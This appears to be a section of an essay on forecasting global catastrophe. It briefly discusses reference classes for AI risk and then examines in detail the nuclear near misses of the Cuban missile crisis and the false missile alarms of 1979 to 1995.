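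Narayanan and Kapoor's later work treats AI as a normal technology, which may look inconsistent because that is also a reference class. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises their choice of class and their view that AI is merely a new tool. But Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that past technologies can be a fair guide to how quickly businesses adopt AI, since many have spread through an economy, but no guide to whether AI kills everyone, since none has caused human extinction.

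Their objection is strongest for extinction and somewhat weaker for global catastrophe, where forecasters can learn from at least two plagues and many smaller disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing government policy on such forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. They don't object to forecasts as academic work, and they accept that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative insights.

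If they are right, the record of past technologies is grounds for neither reassurance nor alarm. Someone who rejects a 10% estimate because there is no proper reference class cannot then use the 24 technologies to show that the risk is 2%, or close to zero. The policymaker would instead have to examine the specific ways AI might cause a catastrophe and how well the safeguards against them work.

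## The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962

A forecaster who puts fission on the list has to decide how much to count its near misses, the most important of which happened in October 1962. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris 2012), which counts the nuclear weapons on both sides, notes general agreement that the crisis was the closest the world has come to nuclear war. Several of the near-launches happened on Saturday 27 October.

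The crisis began on 14 October, when an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile bases that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. President Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of the island. He also warned that if anyone launched a missile from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere, the United States would respond with a full attack on the Soviet Union.

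On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he also demanded that the Americans take their own missiles out of Turkey. The change confused Kennedy's advisers, as a White House tape in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday* shows. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey.

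### Two very unequal arsenals

The United States had about 26,400 nuclear weapons in October 1962 and the Soviet Union about 3,300. Most of these were short-range or in storage. Kristensen and Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimate that at the peak of the crisis the Americans had about 3,500 ready to use and the Soviets perhaps 300 to 500.

Only about 42 missiles on Soviet territory could reach the United States, according to Norris. The Soviet Union also had 160 long-range bombers, which would have had to get past strong air defences, and more than 550 shorter-range missiles, many of them probably aimed at Europe. The missiles in Cuba would have added to the threat, but it is unclear how many were ready. Norris gives a figure of six to eight on 28 October, citing their commander, Igor Statsenko. But in a December 1962 report published by the National Security Archive (2013), Statsenko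 wrote that all 24 launchers could have fired on 27 October.

A war in 1962 would therefore have been much more one-sided than a war in the 1980s, when either superpower could have destroyed the other. The Soviet Union and Europe would probably have suffered most. A tenth of humanity was then about 310 million, more than the population of the Soviet Union. The Harvard Gazette (2007) mentions an estimate of 100 million deaths, or about 3% of humanity, which would not have been a global catastrophe. But Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American war plans, recalled that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected their attack to kill about 600 million people, nearly a fifth of humanity. The plan covered China as well as the Soviet bloc, and fallout would have drifted over allied and neutral countries. By October 1962 a newer plan gave the president ways to spare China and some cities, so the toll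 could have been lower.

These figures do not include famine. Norris estimates that a full American attack would have totaled 6,300 megatons, about fourteen times the combined yield of the 4,400 warheads in the famine study by Xia and colleagues. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* gives a much lower figure of 50,000 to 100,000 Hiroshima bombs for both sides together, or roughly 750 to 1,500 megatons. Norris's estimate seems better founded, because he worked from a Pentagon memorandum of November 1962 in which the average weapon had a yield of 1.8 megatons. Large bombs burn less area per megaton than small ones, and many would have hit airfields far from any city, so we cannot work out from these totals how much soot a war would have produced. Still, the weapons of 1962 were probably enough to cause a serious famine.

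### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. American ships found one of them, B-59, and tried to make it surface by dropping practice depth charges, which have about the force of a hand grenade. B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October because its batteries were flat.

Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was on board. The National Security Archive (2022) has translated his only known public account, a talk he gave in 1997. Arkhipov described blinding searchlights, more than 300 shells, and planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower. He said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, "could not even understand what was happening" and could have ordered an emergency dive by instinct. Once they were under water, Arkhipov said, nobody would have wondered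 whether the plane had been shooting at them or around them. He did not say that Savitsky had tried to use the nuclear torpedo, and did not mention his own part.

The more dramatic claims come from men who did not see what happened on the conning tower. Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept unit, told a journalist in the 1990s that Savitsky had ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had started and called for a dive and for the torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment blocked the stairway, so Savitsky could not get down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

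Scouras's *Framing the Questions* tells the more popular story, in which depth charges are exploding around the submarine, three officers must agree before it can fire, and Arkhipov persuades Savitsky to surface instead. In 2002 Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, summed it up as "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. If Ketov was right, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, and it passed because Arkhipov recognised a signal, not because he refused his consent. The evidence suggests that Savitsky panicked for a few minutes and probably called for the torpedo, and that Arkhipov helped to stop him. The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted that December, so historians have to rely on what the men remembered decades later.

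Writers also disagree about whether Savitsky knew what the practice depth charges meant. Washington had described the signals to Moscow on 25 October. Theodore Voorhees, a lawyer who has written a history of the crisis, presumes that Savitsky had heard about them. The historian Sheldon Stern's review of that book, *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (History News Network, 2020), cites the journalist Michael Dobbs, who found that Moscow never told the submarines. Dobbs's account is more convincing, because Voorhees offers only a presumption.

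B-59 may not have been the only dangerous submarine. Savranskaya (2005) concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once.

### The U-2 over Cuba

Nobody disputes that earlier on 27 October, Soviet troops shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, reported in *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev* (1962) that the plane had spent an hour and 21 minutes over the island and that the troops fired two missiles to keep the United States from getting its photographs.

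According to Station HYPO's blog post *Without a Warning* (2016), a general in charge of air defence ordered the shootdown after failing to reach the Soviet commander in Cuba. Khrushchev had not ordered it. The general had followed the plane on radar and knew that it had flown over a battery of nuclear-capable cruise missiles near the American naval base at Guantanamo. Dobbs also connects the shootdown with the cruise missiles, according to History News Network's *New Book "One Minute to Midnight"*.

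No one came close to firing a nuclear weapon in this incident. The danger was that the Americans would strike back, since Kennedy's advisers had agreed a few days earlier that American planes should bomb any missile site that shot down a U-2. Kennedy decided to wait. Khrushchev was furious with his own side and, according to his son, threatened to send the officer responsible to Siberia.

### The U-2 over Soviet territory

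The same day another U-2, flown by Captain Charles Maultsby from Alaska, lost its way near the North Pole and strayed over Chukotka, in the Soviet Far East. The Air Force said the plane's mission was to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. Nobody told Kennedy or his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, during the hour and a quarter that the plane was missing over Soviet territory, according to the National Security Archive's *Missing Over the Soviet Union* (2008).

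Soviet fighters took off from two bases with orders to shoot Maultsby down. American fighters went to meet him, armed with nuclear missiles instead of their ordinary ones because of the crisis, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. The Soviet fighters could climb to only about 18 kilometres, too low to reach the U-2 at about 21. The two groups of fighters never met, and Maultsby got home.

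The flight was dangerous because an American pilot could have fired a nuclear missile at a Soviet fighter, or Soviet leaders could have mistaken the flight for a last look at their defences before an attack. Voorhees doubts that Soviet leaders were much alarmed, because they took no military action even though American bombers were already on alert. Stern asks whether the flight could have been part of a plan for a first strike. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, read Kennedy what sounded like a prepared explanation within hours, and the Air Force's full report is still secret. This is thin evidence of such a plan, since officials can also draft a cover story for an ordinary mistake.

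### The weapons that American planners did not know about

The Soviet Union had sent Cuba 98 tactical nuclear warheads, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Eighty were for cruise missiles, twelve for short-range rockets and six for bombers. American analysts saw one of the rocket launchers in a photograph on 25 October but discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads. They mistook the cruise missiles for conventional weapons. McNamara and other former officials learned about the warheads only at a conference in Havana in 1992.

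Historians disagree about who could have ordered the use of the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. In September 1962 officials in Moscow drafted an order allowing the commander there, General Issa Pliyev, to use them against an American attack if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given the same permission orally. Norris believes that Pliyev had the authority but that Khrushchev withdrew it after Kennedy's speech on 22 October, while some historians think Pliyev never had it.

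On 27 October, Malinovsky (1962) "categorically" confirmed in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* that Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, could not use any nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. The National Security Archive takes this as indirect evidence that officers in Cuba had thought they could use them without such orders. The wording could also mean that Malinovsky was repeating an existing ban.

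A ban might not have held during an invasion. The National Security Archive's historians believe that the medium-range missiles needed codes from Moscow but that troops could have fired the tactical weapons on their own. They think the troops almost certainly would have done so if Americans had landed. "Almost certainly" seems too strong, given the telegram, but officers who had lost contact with Moscow and were about to lose their positions could plausibly have used the only weapons that could save them.

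Kennedy would first have had to order the invasion, and he was looking for ways to avoid one. He had a fallback plan in which the United Nations would propose trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and he was apparently willing to accept the political damage from a public deal.

### From one weapon to a global catastrophe

Each of these incidents would have killed a tenth of humanity only if several further steps had followed. The table lists those steps.

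| Incident | First use | Retaliation | Escalation to cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59 | Savitsky's order reaches the torpedo officer, the crew obeys, and the torpedo explodes among American ships | The United States attacks Soviet submarines, or bombs Cuba | Fighting spreads to Europe or Soviet territory, and both sides launch long-range weapons |
| U-2 over Cuba | Kennedy bombs the missile sites, the fighting leads to an invasion, and Soviet troops fire a tactical weapon | The United States uses nuclear weapons on Soviet forces in Cuba | The Soviet Union hits bases in Turkey or Europe, and the United States attacks Soviet territory |
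| U-2 over Chukotka | An American pilot fires a nuclear missile, or Moscow launches because it expects an attack | The Soviet Union hits bases in Alaska, or the United States responds to the launch | Leaders on either side decide that a full war has begun |
| Tactical weapons | Kennedy orders an invasion, and Soviet troops fire in spite of the ban | The United States uses nuclear weapons on Soviet forces in Cuba | As for the U-2 over Cuba |

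Kennedy's advisers considered these steps at the time. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, recommended bombing the missiles in Cuba. When asked what would happen next, he said he expected the Soviets to destroy the American missiles in Turkey, and the Americans then to destroy a missile base in the Soviet Union. After that, he said, "we hope" that "cooler heads will prevail".

Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, says in Big Think's *Where does diplomacy fail, and when does force take over?* that once either side had used tactical weapons, both would have moved on to strategic ones and continued until neither country was left. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, was less sure. In the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, he doubts that everyone would turn to a full-scale war plan after a limited exchange, because ending the war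 would immediately become extremely important to both sides.

No two nuclear powers have exchanged nuclear strikes, so no record can show which view is right. Kennedy's public warning in 1962 is a reason to fear escalation, because it committed him to a full attack if a missile from Cuba hit an American city. But it did not clearly cover a torpedo at sea or a short-range rocket fired at troops on a Cuban beach, which were the more likely ways for a nuclear war to start.

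### What the participants thought the odds were

Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war is the most famous. Sorensen's 1965 biography reports that the odds of the Soviets going "all the way to war" had seemed to Kennedy "somewhere between one out of three and even". Scouras points out that Kennedy did not say nuclear war, though he thinks a conventional war, perhaps over Berlin, would probably have become nuclear. Other writers are less careful. A 2012 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the same figures Kennedy's odds of nuclear war, and the Harvard Gazette attributes them to historians looking back.

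In his 1988 book *Danger and Survival*, Bundy put the risk of nuclear war much lower, at up to one in a hundred. He thought the risk was small because Kennedy and Khrushchev both understood what a nuclear war would do. He also wrote that such a risk can be "very small indeed and still much too large for comfort", a line Blanton quotes in an essay on the National Security Archive's website.

The two men were estimating different events, but that explains only part of the gap. If the chance of war was between a third and a half, and the chance of nuclear war was one in a hundred, then only 2% to 3% of such wars would have become nuclear:

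0.01 / 0.5 = 2%

0.01 / 0.33 = 3%

That is hard to believe with 98 tactical warheads in Cuba, so at least one of the estimates was probably far off.

Other participants were just as divided. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, saw no "real risk of a nuclear exchange", while McNamara feared he would not live to see another Saturday night (Hellman 2022, *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, put the chance of a nuclear exchange at one in ten. Ellsberg believes it was higher on 27 October, according to the blog post *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who studies nuclear risk, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at more than 10% and thinks the submarines alone justify this estimate.

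Hellman advises caution about all of the participants' figures, because people sometimes had reasons to exaggerate the danger or play it down. The participants also lacked important facts. Kennedy never learned about the tactical warheads or the nuclear torpedoes, and Bundy published his estimate four years before the Havana conference. Scouras is not sure that knowing these facts would have raised either man's estimate, since both may already have allowed for unpleasant surprises of this kind.

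### Luck and restraint

Voorhees argues that the crisis was much less dangerous than most people think. Both leaders were determined to avoid war, controlled the important decisions themselves, and could settle whenever they chose because the missiles in Cuba and Turkey were theirs to trade. In the last days they were almost competing to make the more generous offer. On this view, if something had gone wrong on 27 October, they would have stepped back again.

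The best evidence for this is the shooting down of a U-2 over Cuba. A Soviet general ordered the attack without permission from Moscow, and it killed the American pilot, but both leaders responded by trying harder to reach a settlement. Moscow also tried to prevent an unauthorised launch, as Malinovsky's telegram to Pliyev shows.

Stern agrees that Kennedy would never have chosen nuclear war, but thinks Voorhees exaggerates how much Moscow could control from thousands of kilometres away. The Soviet embassy in Washington had no direct telephone or radio link to the Kremlin and sent coded messages by commercial telegram, which could take 8 to 12 hours. At least one missile commander in Cuba moved nuclear warheads to his base without permission. Fidel Castro, whom neither leader controlled, urged Khrushchev on 26 October to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded.

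McNamara came to believe that Kennedy and Khrushchev had been "lucky as well as wise". According to the introduction to McNamara's *Forty Years After 13 Days*, he summed up the lessons of a 2002 conference in Havana by saying, "We're damn lucky to be here." William Perry, a later defence secretary, says that neither leader wanted a nuclear war but that they almost blundered into one.

These views are partly compatible, because luck and restraint matter at different steps. Leaders' restraint could not ensure that a signals officer blocked a stairway at the right moment. It could make retaliation less likely after a first use, and the response to Anderson's death suggests that it would have helped. But Anderson was one man, while a nuclear torpedo could have killed hundreds or thousands of sailors, and Stern doubts that Kennedy could have resisted the public's demand for revenge after a loss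 on that scale. Voorhees is probably right that a first use would not automatically have led to a full war, but calling a peaceful outcome inevitable goes well beyond the evidence.

The weapons of the time may also have helped prevent war. Norris argues that the two sides' forces were still immature, so one side's alert did not quickly set off the other's, as it might have later when they watched each other more closely. American superiority gave Khrushchev a strong reason to back down, but it also made a first strike look more attractive to some American officers.

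### Why the incidents are not independent

These incidents had common causes, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate tests that the world happened to pass. American ships were hunting B-59 because of the blockade, and the fighters in Alaska carried nuclear missiles because of the alert. Anderson was photographing Cuba because of the Soviet missiles, and he may have died because his route passed over the cruise missiles.

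The same alert also made ordinary mistakes more dangerous, because it gave officers more reason to believe false alarms. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes how, around midnight on 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm went off at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear missiles, thinking that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway. On 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, because a test tape was running when a satellite came over the horizon.

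The outcomes were also linked, because the same two leaders would have had to respond to each incident. If Kennedy would have held back from a full response to a nuclear attack on American ships, he would probably have done the same after an attack on troops in Cuba. If not, all of the incidents were more dangerous. One incident could also have changed how people understood the next, since a nuclear explosion at sea would have looked much more like the start of a war if it had come a few hours after Anderson's death.

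Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that Anderson's death may instead have helped prevent a nuclear war, presumably because it frightened both leaders into settling before anything worse happened.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of four incidents had a 5% chance of leading to a global catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

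If all four instead depended entirely on how the leaders would respond, either all of them would have led to a catastrophe or none would, and the chance is only 5%. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, since chance events on the submarine had little to do with those over Chukotka.

For the same reason, four escapes in one crisis are weaker evidence that nuclear weapons are safe than four escapes in different decades and under different leaders. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk of nuclear war over 66 years, although it made up only 0.13% of that time. A forecaster should therefore score October 1962 as a single dangerous episode whose total risk depends on all of its incidents, rather than score each incident as a separate partial catastrophe for fission.

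## False alarms from 1979 to 1995

The best-known near-launches after 1962 happened without a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. In most of them, a warning system falsely reported an attack, and officers had a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. Five incidents between 1979 and 1995 appear on most lists of close calls. They are closer to independent tests than the incidents of October 1962, because they happened over fifteen years and under different leaders. But the two American alarms came from the same computer system, and the two incidents of 1983 were less than seven weeks apart.

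### How American officers checked an alarm

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, received data from satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors and from radars that track missiles. A fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor will seldom cause one in the other. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received some of the sensor data directly, so they could partly check NORAD's analysis.

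When something looked suspicious, the four posts held a conference call, which could escalate through three levels. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the alarms for the Senate and reported the numbers in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

| Type of conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
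| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | The president as well | 0 | 0 |

Officers examined 147 possible threats in eighteen months, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. False alarms were an ordinary part of the job. That makes any single alarm less frightening, but it also means the system could have failed on many more occasions than the famous ones.

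### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the command posts' screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Software that simulated an attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. Many accounts say instead that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's introduction to a set of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

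The best evidence about the response is a report that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote for President Carter. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it with a covering note in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Brown wrote that within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed evidence that did not fit a real attack. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. The officers held a threat assessment conference and concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

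In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. According to Brown, no nuclear-armed aircraft moved and nobody put the nuclear forces on higher alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment, so the sources differ by only a couple of minutes.

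Brown had an obvious reason to reassure the president, but he also admitted several mistakes and gave specifics about the sensors. Other official accounts were less careful. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which told NATO allies what had happened, attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert. The National Security Archive, citing Scott Sagan, points out that there was no such alert. The error made the false alarm look less disruptive than it was.

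Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He had probably learned of it from American newspapers, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed anything that day. If it had noticed, Soviet commanders might have put their forces on alert, which would have made the false warning look real to the Americans. When journalists asked about such an escalation the following year, a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

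### June 1980: a faulty chip

Seven months later a 46-cent computer chip caused three more alarms. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The backup centre's screens showed 9,000, which replacing zeros with 2s doesn't explain.

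The alarm on 3 June was more serious. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later they showed 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. Brown set out most of this timeline for Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The alarm lasted 33 minutes.

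Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not look like any sensible plan of attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the alarm to a threat assessment conference. The senators accepted the explanation that the conference was meant to end the incident and tell everyone there was no attack. That seems an odd way to do it, since such a conference set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because of it, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

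On 6 June, engineers were running the computers as they had been on 3 June, to try to find the fault, when the error returned. SAC sent its crews to the bombers again, although everyone now had good reason to distrust the computer, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. SAC's instructions at the time required it to alert crews at any indication of an attack. It later told duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the sensor data before alerting crews.

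The June 1980 incident has the best evidence of the five, because a public Senate inquiry and classified memos written within days of it agree on almost everything. A few questions remain unanswered. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. But GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, concluded in 1981 that changes to the messages and the error checks should prevent a repeat.

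Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to starting a nuclear war. Brown agreed that the safeguards had worked but called the situation "very serious", partly because repeated false alarms could lead officers to ignore a real one.

Sagan, whose *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the standard critical study of these incidents, thought the officials were too comfortable. In his view, if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, the officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. A coinciding test was plausible. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise. One appeared to follow an unusual path, and the Americans held a threat assessment conference about it. If the chip had failed during that exercise, the sensors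 would have detected missiles, and the officers would have lost the simplest reason for dismissing the numbers on their screens.

### September 1983: Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Relations were very bad because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

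Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line when the alarm went off. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, where it would have looked like a rocket's flame. They describe this as a guess, though a well-supported one. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same bases from a different angle, as engineers would if reflections were the problem.

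Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He could not be sure until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should have landed. Writers disagree about what he told his superiors. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says that he broke the rules by not informing them, and that this prevented a "panicked retaliation". According to Chatham House, a think tank in London, he reported the warning to them as a false alarm. The second version is more plausible. Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered officers there calling him for more information.

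Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki 2025) that nobody would have launched on Petrov's information, even if he had called the alarm real. There were at least three more levels of command above him, and ground radars would have picked up real missiles some minutes later. Soviet plans also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. On this account, leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to receive a launch order.

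Chatham House is much more inclined to credit Petrov's "gut feeling" with preventing a disaster, but it also names the preliminary command as the next step. So the two sides agree on what would have come next but disagree about how dangerous it would have been. The command would have removed one barrier to a launch at a tense moment, but the Soviet leaders would still have had to go against their own plans and order an attack before any bomb had fallen. Podvig himself apparently used to find the incident more alarming, as the article he wrote with Forden and Postol called it "all but disastrous".

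Most of the story comes from Petrov, who told it years later, and no Soviet documents comparable to Brown's memos are public. One semi-official Russian history seems to place the alarm in July. Historians have no particular reason to doubt Petrov's honesty. He did not claim to have saved the world, and Russia Matters, a Harvard website on Russian affairs, quotes him saying that "foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism".

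### November 1983: Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise, lasting about five days, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in a European war. No warning system failed. The danger, if there was any, was that Soviet leaders would think the exercise was cover for a real attack and decide to strike first.

The Soviet reaction was unusual. In 1984 American intelligence analysts described extra reconnaissance flights and Soviet air units on heightened readiness in East Germany and Poland, but concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. A 1990 review for the White House, secret until 2015, criticised that conclusion and said the United States might have unknowingly put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger.

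The Conversation gives much of the credit for the peaceful outcome to Leonard Perroots, an American general who saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to raise the alert level of Western forces. His decision was important if Soviet commanders were frightened, because a Western response would have seemed to confirm their fears, but it mattered much less if they were only being careful.

The historian Simon Miles argues for the second possibility in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using archives from former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, he finds that their intelligence services followed Able Archer closely and understood that it was an exercise. He sees no good evidence that the leadership expected an attack. The Soviet records that could settle the matter are mostly still closed, and the American documents supporting the opposing view consist largely of inferences about what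 people in Moscow were thinking. The Soviet decision to put some aircraft on alert is also weak evidence of panic, since SAC had started its bombers' engines twice in June 1980 while its officers doubted that there was an attack. Able Archer is therefore the most doubtful of the five cases, and a forecaster should give it less weight than its fame suggests.

### January 1995: the Norwegian research rocket

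On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw an object that, judging by its size, speed and path, could have been a missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the operators.

The alarm seems to have gone higher up the chain of command than any of the others. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable equipment through which a Russian president can authorise a launch. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he described contacting the military commanders and "following the path of this missile from beginning to end". The rocket flew for about 24 minutes, so the alarm can hardly have lasted longer. It ended when the military saw that the rocket was no threat to Russia.

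Little else is certain. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that the Russian government has never officially disclosed the details, and that the military insisted the system had worked as it should. Yeltsin was in the second month of an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to appear alert and in command. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been some sort of alert but "not a full strategic alert".

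Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* describes the world as having narrowly avoided nuclear war in 1995. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) questions that claim, because officials in Moscow quickly saw the mistake. It is hard to rank the incident above the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, since there was only one rocket, the United States and Russia were on fairly good terms, and Yeltsin had no reason to expect an attack. Still, the alarm reached a president with his nuclear briefcase open, which left fewer people to stop a mistake than when a lieutenant colonel in a bunker received the 1983 alarm.

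### Luck or working safeguards

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House report by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, lists thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they thought nuclear weapons were nearly used. They concluded that individuals had prevented disaster several times by using their own judgement, often against their instructions. Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author, has argued elsewhere that officials and scholars overestimate how well governments control these weapons and underestimate the role of luck. General George Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1991, also saw a role for luck, crediting the peaceful end of the Cold War to "skill, luck and divine intervention", and mostly to the last.

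Bruno Tertrais (2017), a French defence analyst, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *"On the Brink"—Really?* He reviewed the usual cases and argued that most were far from a launch, and that safeguards and leaders' caution, more than luck, prevented one.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as luck. Someone who trusts human judgement less than machinery will see Petrov's decision as luck. Tertrais would count it as a safeguard, because armies put people in warning centres to question the equipment. Brown took the same view of the American alarms, and told Carter that the system was designed to let human judgement override computer mistakes.

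It is more useful to ask how many other people and instruments would have had to fail. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers at four command posts could see that the sensors had detected no attack, so one officer who believed the warning would have made little difference. Someone would also have had to persuade the president to launch while NORAD was denying that there was an attack. Tertrais seems right about these two cases. In September 1983 the warning depended on a single kind of sensor, and Petrov was the first person to assess it, so his judgement probably mattered more. But radar and higher commanders could still have exposed the error. None of the five false alarms looks as dangerous as the events of 27 October 1962.

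Sagan's point about timing is harder to answer because it holds even if none of these alarms came close to starting a war. Officers can easily dismiss a warning when they have no reason to expect an attack, but alarms can also coincide with crises, as the false report of a missile from Cuba did in October 1962. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a leading critic of the launch system, argued that the Americans had made such a coincidence more dangerous by the end of the 1970s. Their war plans by then included an option to launch while an attack was still under way, which in his view weakened the older requirement to confirm the attack first. A forecaster could accept that all five alarms were fairly harmless and still think that the same alarms would have been dangerous during a crisis.

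### Why nobody knows how many there were

Some false alarms stayed secret for decades. The public did not learn of the brief one on 28 May 1980 until the Pentagon released Brown's memo. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted impact time passed, and the object turned out to be a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit. Hart and Goldwater had mentioned the incident in two lines of their report, but Odom's account stayed secret until 2013.

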